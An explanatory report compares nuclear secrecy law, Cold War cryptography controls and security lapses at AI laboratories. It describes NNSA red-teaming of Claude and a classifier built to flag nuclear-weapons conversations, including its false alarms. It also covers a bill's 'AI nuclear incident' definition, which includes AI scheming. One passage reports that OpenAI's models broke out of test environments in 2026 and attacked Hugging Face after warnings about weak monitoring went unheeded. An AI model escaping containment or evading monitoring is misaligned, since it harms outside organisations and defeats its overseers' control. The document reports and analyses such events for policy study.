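The difference between open and closed models is a good practical reason for more caution with open weights, but it does not quite work as a rule about what is secret. A filter does not change the weights behind it, just as locking a document in a safe does not declassify it. The difference fits better with the Act's ban on disclosure, because a company that keeps its weights and blocks the answers has disclosed nothing to the public.

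If a court did treat a closed model's weights as Restricted Data, engineers would need clearances to work with them, and the company would presumably have to move them to approved facilities. The company could not easily separate the secret part, since a model's knowledge of a subject is usually spread across many weights that the model also uses for other purposes.

Even a model that contains no weapon design might be able to work one out from ordinary physics. The government classified what Phillips wrote, but nobody suggested that his knowledge of physics was classified. A court might likewise decide that a model with general scientific ability is not Restricted Data, even if one of its answers is. Zhang and Henderson recognise this difficulty with AI systems that use other software to do their own research, and they want the government to test such systems as well as open models.

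Filters for closed models are imperfect too. Zhang and Henderson call safeguards added after training "fairly porous" and think the Act may therefore already prevent the release of some capable models. No court has ruled on this or said how reliable a filter must be before a company can rely on it.

### What the developer had reason to believe

Whether someone has violated the Act depends on what they intended or had reason to expect, and an AI company could say it did not know what its model would produce.

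Zhang and Henderson doubt that this defence would work. In their reading, once Warren had found the article harmful, he largely assumed that the editors had reason to believe it was. A court that did the same with AI could infer the company's state of mind from the harmful output. The company's own warnings might also count against it. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that frontier models were "substantially closer" to posing real risks in areas that included nuclear weapons.

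But the editors of *The Progressive* had received much more specific warnings. Energy Department officials who had read the article telephoned and met them to explain that publishing it would break the law and help other countries. A company that warns about future models in general has not been told that a particular answer is secret. Its position would be much closer to the magazine's if government testers had extracted Restricted Data from a model and told the company, and the company had then released the model unchanged.

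The case also concerned an injunction, whereas in a criminal trial the prosecution would have to prove the developer's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. If courts counted general warnings as evidence of guilt, companies would have a reason to test less and disclose less of what they found.

### Nuclear knowledge and AI knowledge

Although the Act can cover AI outputs, this does not give the government general power over AI research. Suppose a laboratory discovers a cheaper training method, and a model trained that way can answer questions about bomb design. The answers could be Restricted Data, and on the most aggressive reading the weights could be too. The training method would remain outside the definition, and the laboratory could publish it, because it is knowledge about building AI and is equally useful for training a model that translates novels.

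A method developed specifically to make models better at designing nuclear weapons would be a harder case, because its description might contain weapons information. But very little frontier AI research is like that. Mark and Scher treat limits on AI models separately from limits on AI research, and they cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent Congress could follow to classify the research.

The Act may have more effect on state governments. Zhang and Henderson think it could override part of a law such as California's SB 1047, because the Act has no clause preserving state laws on the same subject. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have made developers liable for mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons. The governor vetoed it, so no court considered whether the Act would override it.

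### Testing models for nuclear risks

The government has so far dealt with nuclear risks from AI through voluntary testing. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, began red teaming Anthropic's Claude models, meaning its experts tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of them. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in one, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

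Government testers have an advantage over company staff because they know which answers are correct and secret. Company staff usually lack the clearances to be told, and officials might give away a secret by explaining why they want a particular answer blocked. Los Alamos's director similarly worried that marking deletions in the Pennsylvania physicists' book could give away secrets.

The NNSA found a partial solution. After a year of testing, it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that it could share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations automatically. Because Anthropic did not want to hand over users' conversations, it generated artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the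 classifier labeled them correctly.

In a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. These figures imply that almost three quarters of the test prompts were about nuclear weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 may have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations could easily flag none of those 80, but it would still raise many false alarms among real users, few of whom ask about nuclear weapons.

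In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic had to use a second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, to recognise them as harmless. The classifier also caught the company's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. By August 2025 it was monitoring some of Claude's traffic, and Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers.

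The arrangement depended on good relations between the company and the government. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over AI safeguards, as PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reports. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* reports that the Energy Department said it was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. This put the nuclear testing in doubt for reasons unrelated to how well it worked.

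Congress has also restricted the NNSA's AI funds to its nuclear security missions, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*. Testing models for nuclear risks presumably qualifies, but the agency could not use that money to inspect AI more generally.

Open-weight models, which worry Zhang and Henderson most, may get less official attention than closed ones. The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* reports that in August 2026 the administration excluded open-weight models from a separate programme of voluntary tests. Those tests are mainly for models with advanced hacking abilities, so we cannot infer from the decision whether the NNSA would test an open model for nuclear risks.

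### The ATOMIC Act

Representatives Jacobs and Maloy's ATOMIC Act would write the testing of AI models for nuclear risks into law as the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program. Large developers would give the programme secure access to their models and the technical information it needs. Researchers would look for models that generate sensitive nuclear information, get around their safeguards or deceive people, and would develop ways to contain these problems.

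Deseret News (2026) reports that the bill defines an "AI nuclear incident" as any of the following:

- an AI system generates information or help that would likely serve to develop, acquire or use a nuclear weapon or nuclear material unlawfully
- it generates Restricted Data
- someone loses control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities
- a foreign terrorist organisation or adversary gains unauthorised access to such a system, manipulates it or interferes with it
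- an AI system schemes in ways that relate to nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles

The second item would connect AI outputs to the Atomic Energy Act more directly than current law does. As reported, it depends on what the system generates and does not mention intent, so testers could record an incident without proving that the developer had reason to expect harm. But recording an incident would not determine whether the developer had committed a crime.

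Descriptions of the bill differ on which companies it would cover. *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from Jacobs' office, says it would cover only developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News says a company could also qualify by using a very large amount of computing power. It gives the threshold for advanced AI as 10<sup>26</sup> operations "per second", probably by mistake. An earlier Senate bill set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> total operations over a model's training, according to Congress Docket.

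A threshold this high leaves out smaller developers. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that testing the biggest companies would effectively cover many of the others, because smaller developers often train their models on the bigger models' answers. Those tests may give testers some idea of what information the smaller models contain, but little idea of how safe they are, because a developer can copy a model's abilities without copying its filters.

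Jacobs calls the bill's measures "common-sense guardrails", while Caprio says the testing is research and "not putting guardrails on it". Caprio's description seems closer to what the sponsors have published. The Energy Department would report to Congress within a year, advise whether more laws were needed, and then report annually over the programme's seven years. The sponsors mention no power to stop a company from releasing a model that fails the tests.

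U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or H.R. 9965, was introduced on 27 July 2026, according to the House record. ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reports that the bill went to the House Science, Space and Technology Committee just before the August recess. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

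## The attempt to keep cryptography secret

Cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, resembles AI research more closely than nuclear physics does. Cryptography consists of mathematics and software. Academics and companies produce much of it, and the same method can protect a bank transfer or a military order. Congress never made cryptographic research born secret. When outsiders began publishing strong codes in the 1970s, officials tried to restrain them with patent law, research grants, voluntary review and export controls.

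Before 1976, few researchers worked on cryptography outside the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes codes for the US government and breaks other countries' codes. That year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a practical public-key system. Banks were starting to move money between computers and needed such methods.

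According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the NSA worried that foreign governments might learn that their codes were weak and adopt better ones, and that academics might publish principles that the United States used in its own codes.

### How a secrecy order works

The NSA's strongest legal tool was the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. In 1917, Congress had first allowed patent officials to keep inventions secret, but only in wartime. The 1951 act extended this power to peacetime because the coming peace treaty with Japan would have ended the secrecy orders from the Second World War.

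The Patent Office screens every application against a classified list of sensitive subjects. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) notes that the most recent publicly available list, from 1971, included solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons. If an application looks sensitive and the government has no property interest in the invention, the office lets defence agencies inspect it. An agency head who believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security" notifies the Commissioner of Patents, who must then issue a secrecy order under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. The Patent Office can point out that the invention is already public, but it cannot refuse to issue the order. The Act therefore lets the government impose secrecy on private inventions that ordinary classification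 does not cover.

The order delays the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. Companies need permission even to tell their own employees about it, unless those employees already knew. Inventors who have already told another American must warn that person about the order. According to the patent examiners' manual, the USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022), inventors who have told a foreigner must not mention the order to that person and must instead give the Patent Office the person's name and address. Anyone who knowingly violates an order can go to prison for two years and be fined $10,000. The inventor can also lose the patent application and any claim to compensation.

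A secrecy order lasts for a year, but the agency can renew it any number of times. During a war or a declared national emergency it continues without renewal, and President Truman's emergency of 1950 kept orders in force until March 1979. An inventor can ask the Patent Office to lift the order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor thinks such petitions are unlikely to succeed, since the inventor may not know why the agency objected. By 1980 no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate.

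Inventors can claim compensation for the damage an order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention, but only once the Patent Office finds that it would otherwise grant the patent. Under the U.S. Code, if the two sides cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers just, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Witnesses told the House committee about 29 claims since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders. Defence agencies argued that if the government was the only possible buyer and chose not to buy, secrecy had cost the inventor nothing. General Electric received $400,000 for a radar invention, plus $875,000 for a licence to use it in future, in a 1977 settlement reached 32 years after the secrecy order ended.

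*Invention Secrecy Activity*, from the Federation of American Scientists, uses Patent Office figures and reports 6,471 invention secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. Most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, none on private inventors, and the NSA asked for only two. *Your patent sucks*, a video transcript and so a weaker source, gives a later total of 6,543 and reports 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025.

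### The orders against Davida and Nicolai

In April 1978 the NSA obtained secrecy orders against two groups of private inventors. One order covered a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had designed to keep intruders out of computers. The order suppressed work supported by another federal agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which is the government's main funder of basic research outside medicine.

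Davida's case reached the newspapers, and his university's chancellor took it up with the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later called the order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had requested it, and the agency had no procedure for challenging them. Inman set up a committee of senior staff, which found that the material had already been published. The NSA withdrew the order within months.

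Inman still rejected the complaint that the NSA had attacked academic freedom. He said that someone who applies for a patent wants to profit from an idea, and that if Davida had published in a journal instead, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". His defense also showed the Act's main weakness, that a researcher can avoid it by not applying for a patent.

The other order went to Carl Nicolai and three colleagues, who had invented the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio. Time reported that it cost about $100, far less than similar devices, and that the inventors had turned down research contracts and consulting work from the NSA. They applied for a patent in October 1977. Nearly six months later they received the order, which did not explain who wanted secrecy or why, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*.

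The NSA's own experts disagreed about whether to classify the device. According to a declassified document quoted in *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier on Security, 2021), the research directorate and the directorate that protects American communications both opposed it. One senior official wrote that so many similar systems were public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The Operations directorate still wanted a secrecy order. The NSA withdrew this order too, later in 1978. By 1980 it had only seven orders in force, and six covered inventions more than 40 years old.

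### Why the Act reaches little AI research

AI companies rarely need a patent before they use a discovery. A patent application must describe the method well enough for a competent engineer to reproduce it, and a company would struggle to detect rivals using it in their own data centres. Companies therefore often keep training methods as trade secrets, or publish them before the government has had much time to react. Google filed a provisional patent application for the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in May 2017 and published the paper in June.

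US law also gives inventors a year after publishing to apply for a patent. Nestor argues that a reform that took effect in 2013 widened this grace period and so made secrecy orders less effective. An order can arrive too late to keep an invention secret. In January 1987 the Army obtained one on a method of proving identity that Shamir and two Israeli colleagues had already presented at conferences, and the government had to withdraw it within weeks.

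A secrecy order could still disrupt an AI company that did apply for a patent. The company could presumably keep using its method, but it would need permission to explain it to each new engineer.

### The NSA turns to research grants

The NSA also tried to influence research at an earlier stage. In 1975 a researcher who worked with the agency told an NSF official that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The NSF's lawyers found no such law. Two NSA officials visited the NSF in 1977 and suggested that a presidential directive gave them "control" over the field. The NSF official replied that his lawyers knew of no such directive, and the NSA officials said they would have to get a law passed.

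The NSF agreed to send the NSA its cryptography proposals for technical comment, but it would not accept secret advice to reject a project. In August 1980 the NSF nevertheless told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal, because the NSA wanted to pay for them. Adleman said he would not take the NSA's money because he worried that the agency might later want to classify his work and cut off his funds if he refused. The House committee found no "shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified, but warned that regulations or agreements might give them that status if Congress did nothing.

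### Voluntary review

Inman wanted a compromise between classification and complete academic freedom. In October 1978 he gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director and called for a "dialogue" with academics. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to work out the terms. Its members included Davida, Hellman and the NSA's general counsel.

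The academics were negotiating without a copy of an important Justice Department opinion. In May 1978 the department's lawyers had advised the White House that the arms export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on private scientists' cryptographic ideas. They thought a narrower system of prepublication review might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. Inman disagreed with the opinion, and the government kept it from the public for almost two years. The study group's public members still had no copy in mid-September 1980.

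In February 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication. The NSA would reply promptly and explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed. If an author disagreed, a committee chosen by the NSA and the President's science adviser could give its opinion, but the author could still publish. Davida dissented because he thought even voluntary restraints would damage research.

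Some researchers submitted papers, and the NSA seldom asked for changes. The scheme gradually lost importance because it was voluntary and many cryptographers worked abroad. In 1989 the NSA persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed the controls, got a copy and posted it on the internet.

The physicists who agreed to a similar scheme in 1940 shared its goal of keeping their results from Germany. The NSA was asking cryptographers, in peacetime, to protect its ability to read other people's messages, but many cryptographers thought better codes for the public mattered more.

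### Directive 189

In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, warned scientists that if they did not accept some review of their papers, the public would demand harsher laws. He worried about Soviet use of American technology in many fields. The National Academy of Sciences appointed a panel, which reported that the Soviet Union was gaining much from American technology but very little of this came from open university research.

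President Reagan largely accepted the panel's approach in National Security Decision Directive 189, signed in September 1985. Its policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". The directive tells agencies to classify the results of government-funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories if national security requires controlling them. Agencies may not restrict unclassified results in lesser ways, such as by requiring approval of papers, unless a statute provides for it.

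The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development. The definition would cover a federally funded university group's research on training methods, but not an AI company's unpublished work on the same methods. A later president could revoke the directive because it is only presidential policy, although the George W. Bush administration reaffirmed it after the September 2001 attacks.

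Cryptographers gained less from the directive than other scientists did, because it left export law in place.

### Bernstein and source code as speech

Until 1996 the State Department controlled encryption software under the same rules as weapons. Putting a program on the internet could count as exporting it, because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. In 1992 he asked the department whether he could publish the paper and the code, and it told him he needed a licence.

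Bernstein sued in 1995. He argued, as Mark and Scher recount, that the rules stopped him from teaching his method or discussing it at conferences. The government replied that it was regulating what the code did, since anyone with a computer could use it to encrypt messages. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

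In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, and that code does not lose its protection just because a machine can also run it. It also objected that officials could refuse a licence almost at will, without a firm deadline or proper review by a court. The panel left open whether object code, the version that machines run, is speech, although Mark and Scher read the decision as holding that it is not. This matters for later arguments about whether model weights count as speech.

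The ruling never became a binding precedent. The appeals court withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did.

Other courts had trouble with the same distinction. The State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which included printed source code, but refused to let the engineer Philip Karn export the same code on a disk. A judge in Washington upheld the refusal in 1996. In April 2000 a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges may consider its function when deciding how far the government can regulate it.

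### What the controls gained and what they cost

The government relaxed the export rules in stages. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export ordinary encryption software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over the controls, let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. It also let programmers post free source code online if they notified the government.

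The NSA could probably read much of the world's traffic more easily for some years, because large companies obeyed the rules and many shipped weak encryption abroad. Nobody outside the government can measure how much the NSA gained, because the intelligence is classified and many people would have sent their messages unencrypted anyway.

The harm is easier to see. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message that Netscape's export browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key, using spare time on about 120 computers. The same encryption protected customers who used that browser for shopping or banking. In 2015, after the rules that led to this weak encryption had ended, researchers showed that attackers could make browsers and websites use the old export-grade keys, which many programs still supported.

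A National Research Council committee estimated in 1996 that the controls also cost American companies at least a few hundred million dollars a year in sales. By 1999 a survey had found more than 800 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, so customers abroad could often buy strong encryption from non-American companies.

The controls worked better on large companies' products than on the underlying knowledge. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charging him. In 1997 his supporters printed the source code of a newer version in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

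Even perfect secrecy in America would not have kept public-key cryptography from others. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, worked out its main ideas between 1969 and 1974, and the agency kept this work secret until 1997. Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group discovered the same methods within a few years without knowing about it.

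## Open research culture and security failures at AI laboratories

Unlike academic cryptographers, who had to fight the government for the freedom to publish, AI researchers mostly had that freedom from the start. For much of the 2010s, companies published their best methods almost as readily as universities did. The leading companies have since stopped publishing most of what they know about their newest models, but many of their researchers can still read about and discuss their colleagues' projects. Between 2023 and 2026, outsiders and employees obtained confidential material at several laboratories, and some employees now think this internal openness has become too dangerous.

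### Where the openness comes from

Machine learning developed in universities, where scientists build their careers on published papers. When Google and Facebook began hiring academics in large numbers, they let them keep publishing, partly because many would not have come otherwise. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that encouraged its researchers to publish. Companies also gained from each other's papers, as when OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, which Google had published.

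Researchers also carry knowledge between companies. California, where most of the leading laboratories are, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and by 2023 all eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google.

The companies cut back on publishing first. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method. That year, Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, told members of the House of Representatives that it was rethinking how it published its work because of how China might use it, according to The Washington Times (2024).

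AI laboratories were slower to restrict what their own staff could see. In November 2026 The Indian Express carried a Reuters investigation of OpenAI, based partly on interviews with five people who knew its security practices. Reuters found that OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to keep a more open research culture to attract employees and encourage the creativity that leads to breakthroughs.

Recruitment is probably the most credible of these benefits, because only a few thousand people can do this work and several rich companies want to hire them. In 2024, Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, defended hiring widely. "We need the best and brightest minds working on this technology", he told the New York Times, adding that this came with risks the company had to work out.

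Open access should also speed up research, since an engineer who can search the whole company's code may find that a colleague has already solved the problem. It should help people catch mistakes too, because a researcher can notice a fault in another team's test only if they can read the test. If the story of the near-accident at Oak Ridge is true, compartmentation can make such mistakes dangerous. These gains are hard to estimate at an AI company because no laboratory has run the same research programme both openly and in compartments.

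### The 2023 intrusion and Aschenbrenner's memo

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal Slack discussions and took details about GPT-4, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board that April. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and not to tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

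OpenAI says the hacker saw only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) also quotes the company as saying it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue". The first statement is only partly reassuring, because if details of OpenAI's most advanced model were in those channels, an intruder could read them by getting into any one employee's account. A stricter culture would not necessarily have kept the hacker out, but it would have limited the information the hacker could reach.

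The company decided for itself whether the theft mattered to national security and did not call the FBI, though it had no investigators who could check whether the hacker was working for a government. Openness had little to do with that decision. A defence contractor that lost classified information would have had to report it. Congress could require AI companies to report thefts like this one without classifying any of their research.

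Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who joined OpenAI after the intrusion, wrote an internal memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He meant that China could infiltrate the company, study its technology, and benefit from the research without doing it. Later that year he shared the memo with some members of the board.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. By his account, the company accused him of leaking information to outsiders, but the dismissal was politically motivated and followed his complaints to the board about security. OpenAI said it appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". It also rejected his description of its security, and pointed out that it had dealt with the 2023 intrusion and told the board about it before he arrived. Aschenbrenner later argued publicly for a government-led AI project.

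Outsiders cannot tell which account of the dismissal is right. If employees believe his version, they may hesitate to report weaknesses, which would make the company less secure regardless of its access rules. Government secrecy does not reliably solve this problem, as Oppenheimer's case showed.

### Shared code and ignored warnings

Some OpenAI employees had complained about security before the company released ChatGPT in late 2022. They told Reuters that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some left their meetings with management believing that the company cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

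Their main example was the company's code, most of which OpenAI kept in a single shared store called a monorepo. Anyone who could open the monorepo could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, explains that a monorepo makes it easier to work across a company's code but doesn't isolate projects from each other as separate stores do.

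OpenAI's monorepo used to have some accidental protection because it was so large and confusing that an intruder might have struggled to find anything valuable. AI agents, including OpenAI's own, can now search that much material quickly, so openness has become riskier even where the company has not changed its rules.

OpenAI replied that it stores much of its most sensitive work separately under strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither model weights nor critical details about the models. Employees had also worried about research documents on Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub. OpenAI said it had restricted access to sensitive work, and one of Reuters' sources confirmed this.

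Three people told Reuters that OpenAI researchers often modified the company's internal tools, including the sandboxes (closed environments for testing new models), and that nobody regularly checked whether these changes were secure. OpenAI said it now conducts regular reviews. It also credited Dane Stuckey, who became its chief information security officer in October 2024, with a strong approach to security.

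In 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and other organisations. Two employees had earlier emailed executives to say that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes every security concern seriously and has internal channels for them, but admitted "a need to move faster".

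Haste was the main cause of this failure. Even if management had restricted the work to the testing team, it could still have let the team skip its precautions. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, blames competition. He wrote of the companies' leaders that "it is more important to them to move fast than to be secure". A classified project racing against China might be just as rushed, and fewer outsiders would find out if it skipped precautions.

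### Outsiders reach OpenAI's code in July 2026

In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security start-up, broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used one of them to reach OpenAI's monorepo. They started with a flaw connected with OpenAI's public discussion forum, which ran on another company's software, and reached the monorepo within 72 hours using Anthropic's Claude models. They submitted one harmless proposed change to prove their access, then stopped.

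The researchers were looking for flaws under OpenAI's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who report weaknesses. They said they did not read or download the private source code. OpenAI recorded only "limited reads" of descriptive data about its code repositories, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI hack*. The company fixed the flaws, cancelled the affected logins, thanked the researchers and paid them $6,500.

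Other independent researchers told the New York Times that they had found similar weaknesses that would have let them see internal code and users' conversations, and that OpenAI had at first disregarded their reports. OpenAI said it had acted on such reports immediately.

A stricter research culture, even one in which staff never discussed their work, would not have fixed the software flaws that let Hacktron in. But OpenAI's wide internal access made the break-in more serious, because one employee's account gave access to code from many projects. Employees also connect their ChatGPT accounts to email and Slack, so the same account could have exposed their messages. Hacktron called the possible reach "huge" but did not test it, so we don't know what OpenAI's separate stores would have kept from a hostile intruder.

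### The recorder in the conference room

Several former OpenAI employees told Reuters that they were not surprised when the company found a recording device in its offices. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, of hiding it behind a television in an executive conference room around 28 September 2026. Staff found it two days later. OpenAI used its own models to work out what the device did and who had probably planted it. The company also called in the FBI and dismissed Alfozan.

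Alfozan is charged with unlawful interception of spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

Prosecutors say investigators found 540 recordings on one of the employee's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. According to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, they also say he made transcripts with AI, sorted them by date and uploaded some of the recordings to an online storage service. They say the recorded meetings took place at various points in September. If that is right, he had been recording for weeks before the recorder that staff found was planted.

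The engineer's purpose in making the recordings is less clear. Prosecutors say that he was in touch with Saudi Arabia's communications minister and that a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit him for a new AI company. They also say he used an internal AI tool to search for documents about OpenAI's dealings with Saudi officials. His lawyers reply that the government has shown no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence. They describe him as merely an over-curious tinkerer, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*.

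In November prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that the engineer had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. A week later one of them said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The two statements are compatible, since he could have had the material without stealing it. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now".

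OpenAI said it had no sign that anyone had improperly accessed or taken source code, model weights or customer data, according to Origo's *Lehallgatóeszközt találtak az OpenAI vezetői irodájában, egy mérnök rejtette el* (2026). That statement does not cover what people said in meetings.

The allegation about the internal AI tool is the most relevant to open culture. Under a need-to-know rule, an engineer would have had no access to documents about which executives were going to meet Saudi ministers. The bugging is harder to blame on openness, because the executives were not sharing those conversations with the staff, which is presumably why somebody needed a hidden recorder to hear them. Locks on the room and regular searches are better protection against bugging, and a routine check found this device.

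Government clearance rules would probably have kept Alfozan out, because the United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens. They would also have kept out many of the foreign researchers American laboratories depend on. Federal and California law prohibited OpenAI from rejecting him for being Saudi.

### Linwei Ding and the Economic Espionage Act

In Google's best-known security failure, an engineer copied files he already had access to. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google in 2019, worked on the software and hardware of its supercomputing data centres. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to his personal account on Google's own cloud service, and he continued for almost a year. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left, he downloaded the material to his computer.

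The files described how to build and run the machines Google uses to train AI, including its custom AI chips, a custom networking component and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. No one accused him of taking model weights. The US Department of Justice counted more than 500 files when it first charged him in March 2024, and more than 1,000 in a later indictment.

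While he was copying, a start-up in China offered to make him its chief technology officer. He later founded his own company there, which told people it had experience with Google's platform and needed only to "replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his badge to make him appear to be at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

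Prosecutors used the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes stealing trade secrets a federal crime. The Act contains two offences that differ mainly in what the thief had in mind:

- Economic espionage means taking a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or someone acting for it. The maximum sentence is 15 years for each count.
- Theft of trade secrets means taking one for the economic benefit of anyone other than its owner, while intending or knowing that this will injure the owner. The maximum is 10 years for each count.

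In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of each offence. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned that first conviction, throwing out all seven espionage counts. He found that the evidence could not prove that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Some of the prosecution's most striking evidence came from after that period. In late 2023, after he had copied the files, Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme and offered to help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

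Ding's seven trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision. Chhabria thought the usual range for the offence, zero to six months, was too lenient for a systematic theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. He is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

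This result gives supporters of classification a good argument. A man took the plans for Google's AI supercomputers while looking for business in China, and he was sentenced to less than a year because prosecutors could not prove that he had a foreign government in mind at the relevant time. If the files had been Restricted Data, prosecutors could have used the lesser offence in the Atomic Energy Act, which does not require hostile intent, although they would still have had to prove a disclosure. Congress could also get a similar result by amending the Economic Espionage Act or raising its penalties, without making any research secret.

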